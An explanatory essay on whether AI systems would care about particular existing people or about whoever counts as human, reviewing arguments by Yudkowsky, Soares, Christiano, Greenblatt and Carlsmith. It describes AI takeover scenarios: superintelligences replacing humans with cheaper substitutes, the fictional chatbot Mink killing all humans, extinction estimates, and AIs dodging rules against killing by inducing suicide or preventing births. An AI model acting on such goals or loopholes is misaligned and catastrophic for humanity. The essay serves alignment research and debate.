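# Caring about these people or about whoever counts as human: de re and de dicto care in the values AI systems learn

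## Two ways of caring about people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could care about people in two ways. It could care about particular people, the ones now alive, and go on caring about them whatever became of them. Or it could care about whoever fits the description "human". Philosophers call care for a particular individual *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and care for whoever satisfies a description *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Here, "care" means only that the system's choices reliably favour some people's wellbeing, whether or not the system feels anything.

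The terms "de re" and "de dicto" come from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish the meanings of ambiguous sentences. They entered arguments about AI because the two kinds of care could lead a very powerful system to act very differently. A system that cared only about whoever counts as human might make new humans, or beings close enough to human, instead of preserving the existing ones. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about advanced AI, have argued that substitutes would probably satisfy whatever care for humans an AI had. Paul Christiano, a researcher on aligning AI systems with human aims, thinks a system could well give some weight to what existing people want. Moral philosophers also disagree about the distinction, which Michael Smith used to argue that a good person is not moved by a basic desire to do whatever is right.

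### Wanting a sloop

The standard example is a man who says "I want a sloop", a sloop being a sailing boat with one mast. He may have his eye on a certain boat in the harbour. Or he may want, as Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, put it, "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Logical notation separates the two wishes by the position of one symbol, ∃x, which reads "there is something, x, such that" (∧ reads "and"):

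- A certain sloop: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- Any sloop: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

In the formula for a certain sloop, ∃x stands outside the wish, so the man can have this wish only if the boat exists. In the formula for any sloop, ∃x stands inside the wish, so he could have it even in a world without boats. Quine called the first sense, de re, "relational" and the second, de dicto, "notional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* recommends adding "but no particular one" to force the de dicto sense.

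Care for humans is a want about all of them, not about one boat, but "every" is ambiguous in the same way. The same encyclopedia entry has the police looking for everyone who witnessed an incident. They may have no idea who or how many the witnesses are. Or they may be after four men for unrelated reasons, and those four happen to be all the witnesses there were. With ∀x for "for every x" and → for "if ... then", the two kinds of care come out as follows:

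- De re: ∀x (x is human → the system wants x to fare well)
- De dicto: The system wants that ∀x (x is human → x fares well)

In the de re formula, "human" is only an observer's label for the people the system cares about, not part of what the system wants. In the de dicto formula, the word is part of the want itself, so the system cares about whoever "human" comes to include.

### Having one person in mind

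Quine distrusted formulas in which ∃x stands outside a wish or a belief and binds a variable inside it. His reason was the case of Ralph, who has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and does not think is a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy seems to depend on how one picks Ortcutt out, and the simple formula cannot represent that. Quine instead treated such a belief as a relation among Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself, and he extended this treatment to wishing and striving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains that philosophers who hold that a belief can have the man himself as a constituent reject Quine's objection and keep the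 simple formula.

As the story shows, someone devoted to Ortcutt could walk past him without recognizing him in his brown hat. Caring about a person de re therefore requires a way to keep track of that person, and someone can lose track without ceasing to care about him.

A description can fit exactly one person without making a belief or desire de re. Suppose Ralph reasons that there are finitely many spies and that no two have the same height. He may conclude that the shortest spy is a spy without having anyone in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kaplan denied that this gives Ralph a de re belief about the person who happens to be shortest. Likewise, a system that wanted the oldest living human to be comfortable would have one beneficiary at any moment but no attachment to that person. When that person died, the system would want the next-oldest to be comfortable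 instead.

Ordinary speech hides this distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses a case from Ernest Sosa in which a commanding officer wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow, without knowing who that is. The captain knows it is Smith and tells him, "The CO wants you to go first." But if a shorter recruit joined overnight, the CO would want that recruit to go first instead. Saul Kripke held that remarks like the captain's are natural but not strictly true, like a mother telling her child that a stuffed toy is a duck. People who find an AI system attentive will likewise say that it cares about them, when it may only care about whoever counts as human.

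### Four possible objects of care

The set of humans changes as people are born and die, so "the system cares about humans" can mean more than two things. The system might care about the particular individuals now alive, about whoever is human at any time, about whoever is human and exists now, or about the species, which continues as its members die. Three cases show how these meanings differ.

| Object of care | An equally good newcomer takes someone's place | A child is born | A person changes greatly |
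|---|---|---|---|
| These individuals | A loss, which the newcomer does not make good | The child is outside the care unless the system forms a new attachment | The care stays with the person |
| Whoever is human at any time | No loss, provided the newcomer is human and fares as well | The child counts like anyone else | The care lasts while the person still counts as human |
| Whoever is human and exists now | With "now" as a fixed date, a loss; with a moving "now", a loss beforehand and none afterwards | With a fixed date, the child is outside; with a moving "now", inside from birth | With a fixed date, the care stays; with a moving "now", it lasts while the person counts as human |
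| The species | No loss, since the line goes on | Good, as a continuation of the line | No matter, unless so many change that the line ends |

The verdicts in the row for humans who exist now depend on what "now" means. If it means a fixed date, such as the day the system began to operate, nobody born or built later can fit the description, and the verdicts match those of care for these individuals in all three cases. The two kinds of care still differ slightly, because a dated description covers a hermit whom no census recorded, while care for a set of known people might not. But a dated description would protect the present population against replacement about as well as de re care does. People are exposed to replacement when latecomers can satisfy the description, as they can with "human" in its ordinary use. If "now" means the current moment, whenever that is, the system has reason to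 protect today's people today, but if they were replaced anyway, it would care about the newcomers instead and have no reason to want the originals back.

Care for the human species is de re towards the species and de dicto towards its members. Its object is one particular lineage, so a humanlike race built from scratch might not count. But any member of the lineage could be swapped for another, just as any sloop will do for the man who wants one.

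The table also shows a problem with caring only about these individuals, which is that a child born tomorrow has no standing of its own. People avoid this problem by having both kinds of care and moving from one to the other. A couple who want a child have no particular child in mind, but a year after the birth they want this one and would be appalled if a stranger offered them a healthier baby in exchange. De re care also faces an old difficulty when someone changes greatly. It follows a person only as long as they remain the same person, and philosophers disagree about how much change a person can survive.

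### The substitution test

The replacement case supplies a general test, called the substitution test. Suppose a person were replaced by someone else who fits the description at least as well. If the one who cares would count anything as lost, at least part of the care is de re. If not, it is de dicto.

Philosophers of love have used much the same test. Robert Kraut compared valuing a loved one as irreplaceable to the way a proper name refers on Kripke's account, an idea that *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability* (Grau and Pury, 2013) examines. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "Jupiter" refers to the same planet in every possible situation, even those in which the planet never formed, whereas "the number of planets" would refer to a different number if there were more of them. De re care stays fixed on its object in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia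 of Philosophy's *Notes to Love*, Kraut also argued that we should resolve worries about whether love is de re by addressing fungibility, that is, whether someone else would do just as well.

The test is whether a trade involves a loss, not whether someone would refuse it. A mother who gave up her child to save a city would lose something that no number of other children could restore, so her care counts as de re. A farmer may refuse to swap his herd for a slightly better one only because moving cattle is a nuisance, which doesn't show attachment to any particular cow. Applying the test fairly means setting aside such inconvenience, along with the grief of third parties and the risk that the replacement will disappoint.

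### Valuing people for their own sake

Caring about people de dicto need not mean using them, because the de re/de dicto distinction is separate from the one between instrumental and final value. Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, as money is, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The de re/de dicto distinction concerns whether someone values this very thing or whatever is of its sort.

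The political philosopher G. A. Cohen came close to merging the two. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the value in it. He thought that anyone who happily destroyed a fine statue to make way for a somewhat better one would be treating the original as a mere vessel of beauty, and so as a means. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that anyone willing to swap a thing must be treating it as a mere means. If you value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and not for anything it can get you, you might lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. It is not obvious that you would have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. Pleasure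 is a clearer example, because a pleasant sensation is plausibly good in itself, yet nobody has reason to keep a particular one when a slightly better one is available.

Nebel does not conclude that people are like dresses, because he thinks there is reason to preserve a person when that is good for the person, even if someone equally worth caring about could take their place. But his examples show that final value and willingness to substitute can go together. An AI system could value humans for their own sake and still regard each of them as one instance among many possible ones. De dicto care need not be cold, either. A nurse who wants whoever comes onto her ward tonight to be comfortable cares about them in this way before she has met any of them, and she is not using them for anything.

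### What training leaves open

Developers train an AI system's cares into it rather than writing them in line by line. The systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into predictions about what comes next. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous body of writing. At each point, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. The network gradually becomes able to continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people console, rescue and grieve for one another.

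In the second stage, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and human raters, other models or automatic checks give the results a numerical score, called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this way developers turn a model that can continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's into an assistant with a fairly steady character.

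Developers can use the phrase "care about people" in a system's instructions or in the standard raters use to score it. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "I want a sloop", so nobody has to choose between de re and de dicto care at either stage. Training might also produce de se care, whose object depends on who is doing the caring, as with caring about "my kind".

The ambiguity matters little while a system is weak. If a harbour has only one sloop for sale, a man who loves that boat and a man who wants any boat will make the same offer, and their offers will diverge only when a second sloop comes up for sale. Similarly, a system that answers medical questions can help only the humans who already exist, because it has no way of producing others. A system that could grow new people, or run minds in software that met its learned meaning of "human", would have alternatives to the present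 population. Some of them might be easier to keep content, or fit the learned description better, than any living person. No current system can do this, and it is an open question whether a mind in software would have any welfare to protect. But years of good conduct by a system without that power would be evidence that it cares about people in one of these two ways, and would hardly help determine which. Developers could put the substitution test to the system in words, but its answer would itself be a product of the training whose effects they were trying to discover.

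## The view that an AI's care for humans would be met by substitutes

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to make substitutes for people would do so. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everybody if developers built it using anything like current methods. An online supplement to the book answers readers' questions. In several of these, readers hope that the AI would keep people around because it liked something about them.

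The supplement page *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives two examples of this hope. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI pioneer, believed that a system that valued simplicity would come to love humans because humans are good at simplifying. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to make its systems care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans produce truths and arouse curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that whatever feature of humans an AI values, the people now alive are neither the best nor the most efficient source of it.

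### From symmetry to storage

They use symmetry as their example rather than truth or beauty, which sound so pleasant that readers easily drift into fantasy about them. An AI that loved symmetry might not spare us, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and humans make many car wheels. It could arrange the atoms of a human body more symmetrically than they are now, or turn the matter of our civilization into factories for symmetrical objects.

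Even if the AI had a peculiar notion of symmetry that humans satisfied very well and nothing else did, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical living person, or engineer even more symmetrical humans. It would also have no reason to let them move around freely. If it stored them in a small space using few resources, it could make more of them.

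The argument is strong because it is much easier for humans to score high on what an AI values than to score highest. Pointing out that humans are symmetrical, truthful or interesting shows only that they score high. An AI that always takes the best available option would keep present people free and well only if humans scored higher than every other arrangement of matter, these humans scored higher than every other possible human, and leaving them free scored higher than every way of keeping them that used fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about truth, writing that your friends and family "wouldn't be among the cheapest-to-feed, tastiest-to-milk domesticated 'truth' producers."

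Farming provides a partial precedent for such substitution. Hens survive because people have no more efficient way to make eggs, and they are kept in whatever conditions yield the most eggs for the money. Over the last thousand years, farmers have replaced them with breeds that lay faster. For meat, farmers bred birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Cattle farmers decide which cattle may mate, and start-ups are now trying to make beef without cows.

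Horses fared worse, because cars did their main job better. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. They think it would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses of about the same shape that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

### Replaced by something else or by someone else

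These examples support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an AI would value something other than humans. The second is that it would value humans, but only as whoever fits a description. People alive today could die in either case, but a developer who got an AI to value humans would have addressed only the first danger.

The rearranged atoms, the cars and the synthetic beef all illustrate valuing something else, as does the book's story of Mink, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells. Developers train Mink, a fictional chatbot, to keep users chatting. In one version of the story, it grows superintelligent, finds that it prefers synthetic chat partners, kills all humans and spends the rest of time talking to AIs that it has designed to enjoy the conversation with delight. Mink had only ever cared about chat partners, and for a while humans were the only ones it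 had. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, argues that an AI that valued fascination would be in much the same position, since it could build minds more fascinating than ours.

The clones and engineered humans illustrate care under a description. The improved hens and artificial horses share this structure but are weaker evidence, because farmers and riders mostly wanted the animals for their eggs, meat or transport. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better parallel in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they imagine an AI with a drive resembling conservationism. It might preserve humanity in a version edited to its own taste, just as people who love nature might edit out child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites if they could. Many conservationists value nature for its own sake, and some would still accept an improved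 version. But the AI might edit living people instead of making new ones, and whether it had then replaced anyone would depend on how much change a person can survive.

An AI that valued people as historical relics might not need living ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might keep our brains in amber, or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. Such a record would satisfy a wish to preserve history without the upkeep that living people require. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living after superintelligence, the AI sells a copy of Earth's records to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes.

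The supplement also describes care for particular animals. Some horses survived the arrival of the car because their owners loved horses and, as Yudkowsky and Soares write, "cared about their horses in particular." Such an owner would feel a loss if someone swapped her horse for an artificial one, however well it rode. By contrast, few people who campaign for better conditions on chicken farms have a particular hen in mind, so their care is de dicto. It can improve the lives of whichever hens exist, but it gives nobody a reason to keep one hen instead of another.

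An AI could care about the right individuals and still treat them badly. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that cares deeply about its creators and freezes them in amber, or keeps them alive against their will. It might also prevent them from reproducing, make the last generation modestly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. By the substitution test, such an AI's care could still be de re. The low-resource storage in the symmetry argument is a similar case, since it concerns how the AI would treat the humans it had, whoever they were.

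### The price of keeping three people

Some invented numbers show how care under a description and care for particular people would compete inside one system. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources. Three people are alive, each of whom costs 100 units to support and has a welfare of 8. The AI could also make engineered humans, who cost 10 units each and have a welfare of 9. If it cares only about total human welfare, and the newcomers count as human, it compares two plans:

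- Replace everyone: 100 engineered humans, with a total welfare of 100 × 9 = 900
- Keep the three: 3 × 8 = 24, plus 70 engineered humans on the remaining 700 units, with 70 × 9 = 630, for a total of 654

The AI replaces everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether 900 would be the morally better outcome, but the AI's choice depends only on what it cares about.

An AI that also cared about the three in particular might count their welfare λ extra times. Keeping them would then score 654 + 24λ, which beats 900 only if λ exceeds 246 ÷ 24 = 10.25. The AI would have to weigh a living person's welfare more than eleven times as heavily as a newcomer's. With a smaller λ, it would still care about the three in particular but would not keep them.

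The same threshold comes from comparing how much welfare a unit of resources produces. A unit produces 0.9 when spent on a newcomer and 0.08 when spent on a living person, a ratio of 11.25. The threshold for λ is that ratio minus 1, or 10.25. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so an AI with more resources would be no more lenient.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) imagines far more efficient substitutes, which he calls super-beneficiaries. The resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries ten times as happy. By the same arithmetic, λ would have to exceed 99,999. Super-beneficiaries need not be human, so an AI would switch to them if it cared about wellbeing in general, or if its concept of "human" were broad enough to include them.

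### Care that can be satisfied

The calculation assumed that the AI always wants more human welfare. Suppose instead that its care for humans in general stops at fifty people, so a fifty-first adds nothing. Fifty engineered humans would require 500 units and have a total welfare of 450. The three living people and 47 engineered humans would require 770 units and have a total welfare of 447. The AI has enough units for either group, so the living people's greater needs no longer count against them. Only their slightly lower welfare does, and a λ above 0.125 is enough to save them. If the AI wanted only fifty humans who were reasonably well off, any λ above zero would save them.

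The AI has to be able to reach the limit without removing anyone. With the three alive, its budget supports 73 people in all, so if its care stopped at a hundred people, the threshold would be 10.25 again.

The AI would also have 500 units of resources left over if it replaced the three and 230 if it kept them. If it had another use for the extra 270, that would be a reason to replace the three. The table shows how the threshold moves as individual assumptions change.

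| Case | Score for replacing everyone | Score for keeping the three, before λ | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 900 | 654 | 10.25 |
| Engineered humans cost 1 unit | 9,000 | 6,324 | 111.5 |
| Engineered humans cost 100 units, like the living | 90 | 87 | 0.125 |
| The AI supports the living for 10 units each, at the same welfare | 900 | 897 | 0.125 |
| Care stops at fifty humans, and spare units are worthless | 450 | 447 | 0.125 |
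| Care stops at fifty humans, and each spare unit is worth 0.1 | 500 | 470 | 1.25 |

The argument depends mainly on substitutes needing fewer resources than the living. If newcomers needed as many, even a slight attachment to the living would protect them. At present, nobody can make an adult human, so an AI that wanted humans would have to make do with the existing ones. But technology tends to reduce the resources needed to make things, and a λ of 11 that protected the three when a newcomer needed 10 units would fail long before that number fell to 1. The AI might also find a way to support the living at the same welfare with fewer resources, which would protect them from replacement. This assumes that storing them with so few resources would take away nothing that the AI counted as welfare.

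Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have some further use for whatever it could save. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, quotes their argument from the book that among an AI's many complicated preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended". One such preference makes the whole set impossible to satisfy fully. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar danger for AI systems that want high scores. If nine tenths of a system's motivation were easy to satisfy and one tenth were ambitious, satisfying the easy part would leave the ambitious part to determine what the system did. Likewise, what an AI did once it had its fifty humans would depend on its other preferences.

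Carlsmith doubts two steps in this reasoning. An AI with strange motives need not have many of them, since it might end up wanting only something like reward. And even if one of its preferences gave it a reason to take over the world, it might still choose not to, because it was averse to the means or afraid of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, which may be true of a vastly superior AI but not of the less powerful systems that developers will have to make safe first.

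In the example, an aversion to killing worth 82 points of welfare per victim would protect the three people as much as a λ of 10.25 would. But like λ, an aversion of fixed size protects them less as substitutes take fewer resources to make.

### A reserve and a rule

Particular care could take the form of a budget instead of a weight. A man may set aside money for his old dog's medicine and never compare the bill with the price of a puppy. Similarly, if the AI reserves 300 units for the three living people, they survive and it uses the other 700 on newcomers. It ends up with 654 and does not treat the missing 246 as a reason to reconsider, however few units each newcomer comes to require.

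If an AI reserves a share of its resources for people, they do better when it has more resources, which isn't true if it only gives them some weight. If supporting one person takes 100 units, a thousandth of 1,000 units supports nobody, but a thousandth of a million units supports ten people. This is why people find it attractive to think that an AI might spare humanity a millionth or a billionth of the universe. Christiano thinks an AI could well give existing people some weight. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this hope is an illusion, though only as their best guess.

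Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons. First, an AI's preferences would affect one another, so the others would probably distort its preference for preserving humans and lead it to edit those humans. Second, giving an AI only some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect that outcome, but it shows how people with an ample reserve could still have a bad life. Soares has also argued that there are many ways to satisfy people's preferences, most of which those people would not want.

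A rule against killing could protect the three even if the AI had no special care for them. Barrington proposes that an AI should compare its options by how far they break its duties, and let the value of the results decide only between options that tie. The AI weighs each possible breach by its probability and rounds the total, so that it can act at all. A small risk of killing one person may then count as nothing, while the same risk of killing billions does not. Such an AI could believe that 900 was better than 654 and still not replace the three, because that would mean killing them. Carlsmith also puts his hope mainly in AIs that reject certain actions, and less in AIs that want the same future we do.

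An AI may find ways around a rule. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. It might also prevent births and bring in substitutes as the last generation died of old age. Caring about the particular people now alive would not rule this out either, because that care would not extend to the children they never had.

### How human a substitute must be

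Clones and engineered humans are human in the ordinary sense, so the argument works even if the AI has learned our concept exactly. A looser concept makes the problem worse because it also allows substitutes that take fewer resources. As an illustration rather than a prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that counts all life forms almost equally as "people" and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

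Barrington describes how a loose concept might arise from an attempt to protect humans. Suppose developers train an AI to believe that some group of humans is worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. He thinks this belief is false and that a capable AI would either discard it or look for something that made it true. It might conclude that human DNA is what matters, and then replace people with creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. This is a good objection to protecting people with a false belief about their value, but it is weaker against particular care, which needs no such belief. A father can refuse to trade his daughter for another child without thinking she is worth more than other children.

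A stricter concept of "human" would make substitutes require more resources. If "human" meant someone born to human parents and brought up among other people, a newcomer might require nearly as many resources as a living person, and a small λ would be enough to prevent substitution. A description that included a fixed date would exclude newcomers altogether.

Training on human writing might give an AI a fairly accurate concept of "human". In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but think this hardly helps, because the AI would still have to care in exactly the right way. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, particularly on images designed to fool them, but are still reliable enough to use. An AI's motives might likewise be strange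 but still lead to safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets.

The comparison with a program that sorts photographs is less reassuring for an AI that makes its own humans. The program sorts the photographs people give it, whereas an AI looking for whatever counts as human and takes the fewest resources to make would be searching for cases in which its concept of a human is wrong. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He grants that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to an extreme would produce a world of almost no value to humans, and concludes that developers should avoid building AIs that pursue such goals.

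### A goal that points at humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI could in theory have preferences about humans that led it to treat us well, as long as those preferences were really about us and not about symmetry or truth. In a footnote to their discussion of AIs that care a little, they add that developers could give the AI a goal that "points at" humanity in particular, and at whatever humans are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser and knew more. Developers would then not have to list every human value and give each the right weight.

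"Humanity in particular" could mean the species or the people now alive. If it means the species, the AI might still replace its current members with others of the same lineage. The other half of the goal, caring about what people are trying to do, would protect present people, since most of them are trying, among other things, to stay alive. This would give the AI a reason to keep them that would not apply to people who did not yet exist.

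Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could one day build such an AI, but they do not think developers can do it with present training methods, especially while racing competitors.

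## The view that an AI could care about the people who already exist

Paul Christiano thinks some care for present people might arise without anyone aiming for it so carefully. In an online exchange with Soares, he agreed that handing the future to an AI would probably be a grave mistake, and he did not dispute that broadly humane values would have to come from somewhere. He disputed only that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

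### Actual cows

Christiano started from how people treat animals. He thinks people have tastes about cows but also care a little about whether existing cows get what they want. If people had only these tastes, some highly optimized "cow-shaped objects" might suit them better than cows do. But people try to work out what a cow wants, and they avoid doing things to it that it would find crazy and perverse if it understood them. They kill cows, but only when this helps them get something else they want, and not for an arbitrarily small gain.

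Christiano called this kindness, though he thought it a poor name. In his sense, an agent (anything that has preferences and acts on them) is kind if it gives some weight to what the weaker agents that actually exist want. He measured kindness roughly by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them get what they want. He guessed that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on weak agents of all kinds, with only a small part going to cows.

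Christiano was talking about tiny amounts of kindness, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but too little for a big sacrifice. Human kindness doesn't protect cows because people want beef a great deal, and they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Whether the same amount of kindness in an AI would protect humans depends on how much the AI would gain by killing them.

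### The only smart mind anyone has observed

Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think there was about a 90 per cent chance that an AI's kindness would fall below one part in a trillion. But humans, the only kind of smart mind anyone has observed, have more than one part in a million. He argued that being so confident that AIs will differ requires a reason to think humans are unusual, and he considered several possible reasons.

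Humans may ask whether an AI would be kind only because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano agreed that this objection would undermine a similar argument about art, because only a species that loved art would think to ask whether its AI would love art too. But any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it.

Human kindness may instead be an accident of evolution, an attachment to babies or relatives that mistakenly extends to strangers and animals. Christiano replied that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and still care slightly about both. Training could produce kindness by a similar accident, since developers reward systems for doing what people like and for appearing kind.

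He also thought a mind with messy preferences was more likely to be kind. Suppose an AI had a thousand preferences of similar strength, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance of at least one kind preference would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a single one would give the AI far more kindness than Christiano's argument requires. But this calculation assumes the preferences are independent. If the same feature of training shaped all of them, they might all lack kindness.

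Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind. For instance, early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against Yudkowsky. If a species' kindness is the sum of ten independent factors of similar size, it varies between species, relative to its average, only about a third as much as it would with a single factor (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Humans would then be less likely to be an extreme case.

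That helps only if comparable factors act on AIs, and Soares has argued elsewhere that they may not. Humans may feel another's pain because they use the same mental machinery to model other people as to model themselves, and an AI might have no such overlap. It could also win allies without kindness, for example by keeping a reputation for honesty or making its thinking easy to inspect. Christiano answered that other factors favor kindness in AIs, including that developers train them to imitate humans known to be kind.

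Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very smart, and if it had kept optimizing them as they grew smarter, they might eventually have stopped being kind. But developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. He thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that an AI would lose its kindness if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

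Soares restated Christiano's argument in terms of odds. Having seen kindness arise in the only smart minds we know, we might start with about a 50 per cent chance that it will arise again. Pointing to peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent. On this argument, one observation cannot establish that AIs will be kind, but it makes it hard to justify being nearly certain that they won't.

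### What a tiny share would buy

Even a trillionth of an AI's resources could be large. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of those stars would be a hundred million.

Keeping people alive might take more than a trillionth of the AIs' resources, but still only a tiny share. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that share in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that if AIs took over and had no motive to keep people alive, their industry would kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people physically alive would probably slow that industry by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth.

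A small motive to spare people could still fail. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or several AIs might be in a race where slowing down would be too risky for any of them. A very capable AI might also never act on something that mattered so little to it. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive at perhaps 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at around 20 per cent. The chance that they would have a motive and that it would be enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent. The 85 per cent covers both kind AIs and those that would spare people only because someone else with power would compensate them for it.

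The argument also assumes that an AI with a small motive to keep people alive would set something aside for them, like the money set aside for the old dog. If the motive is only a small weight in a sum, the AI could spend everything on what it values more, as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches. When readers pressed Greenblatt on this, he said he meant a willingness to give up a little for people's survival.

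Even that would leave people in danger. Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. A reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the same figure and includes the objection that Soares had not explained why the chance was nearer 50 per cent than 1 per cent. That would have required estimating how many more resources an AI could get by killing people.

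Greenblatt expects about half of living people to die in an AI takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from AIs' industrial activity, about 5 from killings that help AIs take or hold power, and another 4 from AIs that want people dead or drastically altered. A tiny amount of kindness in AIs would mainly reduce the risk from industry. It might not save the Earth, since AIs could keep people in shelters while they destroyed the biosphere.

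Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks industry is unlikely to kill people merely as a side effect, because they would fight back.

### A description that selects individuals

Kindness in Christiano's sense begins with a description, "weak agents that exist", which might seem to make it de dicto. Anyone who fits the description comes within the AI's concern, including strangers it has never heard of. But the AI's concern is then for what those individuals want. The notation used earlier for the two ways of caring about humans shows the difference:

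- Kindness: ∀x (x is a weak agent that exists → the AI gives weight to what x wants)
- A wish for satisfied agents: The AI wants that ∀x (x is a weak agent → x gets what x wants)

An AI that wants every weak agent to be satisfied could replace demanding people with undemanding ones. It could even fulfil this wish by leaving no weak agents, because "every weak agent is satisfied" is true if there are none. A kind AI would count either as a loss, since the existing people do not want to die.

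Kindness would stop an AI from replacing people even if it had no favourites among them. Most people want to go on living, and they want their own children to live rather than be replaced by equally happy ones. An AI that gave weight to those wishes would have a reason to keep these particular people, because the wishes are about them. If a woman wanted to see her daughter grow up, replacing the mother with someone else, however content, would not fulfil that wish. So the AI would count something as lost, which is what the substitution test is meant to detect.

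Kindness differs from love, however. Suppose a man sincerely wanted a better man to take his place in his family. His wife would probably refuse. An AI that cared only about what people want would have no reason to object for his sake, though it would still have to consider his wife. Kindness protects people from being replaced because they want to stay, so anything that changed what they wanted could remove that protection.

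Kindness also gives the AI no reason to create anyone new, except that existing people want children. Soares imagined that even a good outcome of this sort might be small, limited and ultimately childless. Cows, and any new weak agents the AI did create, would also fit the description and would compete with humans for the same tiny share of resources.

### Wishes that ruin people

Soares calls Christiano's notion "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many other connotations. He concedes that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks that few of the many ways to satisfy preferences would be good for the people concerned.

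An AI might grant wishes, in which case perhaps only the most careful and conscientious people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. Or it might meet a baby and try to satisfy the baby's preferences, but the baby has no view on whether the AI should let it grow up, and the adult it would become doesn't exist yet. The AI could act on what people say they want, on what their behaviour suggests they want, or on what they would want if they were wiser and knew more. Soares accepted that an AI could work out which of these options humans would endorse on reflection, but he doubted that it would care about that one.

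Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, which would remove the only observed example of such kindness. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil their desires or leave them to mature. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An agent can therefore care about weaker agents and still do nothing to satisfy their preferences, if it can use the same resources for something it likes better.

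Soares's examples show that human kindness comes mixed with a desire to improve others. But the aliens in his story survive and learn about friendship, which most people would consider much better than death. For the argument to support a prediction of extinction, an AI's idea of improvement would have to be much worse for us than ours is for the aliens.

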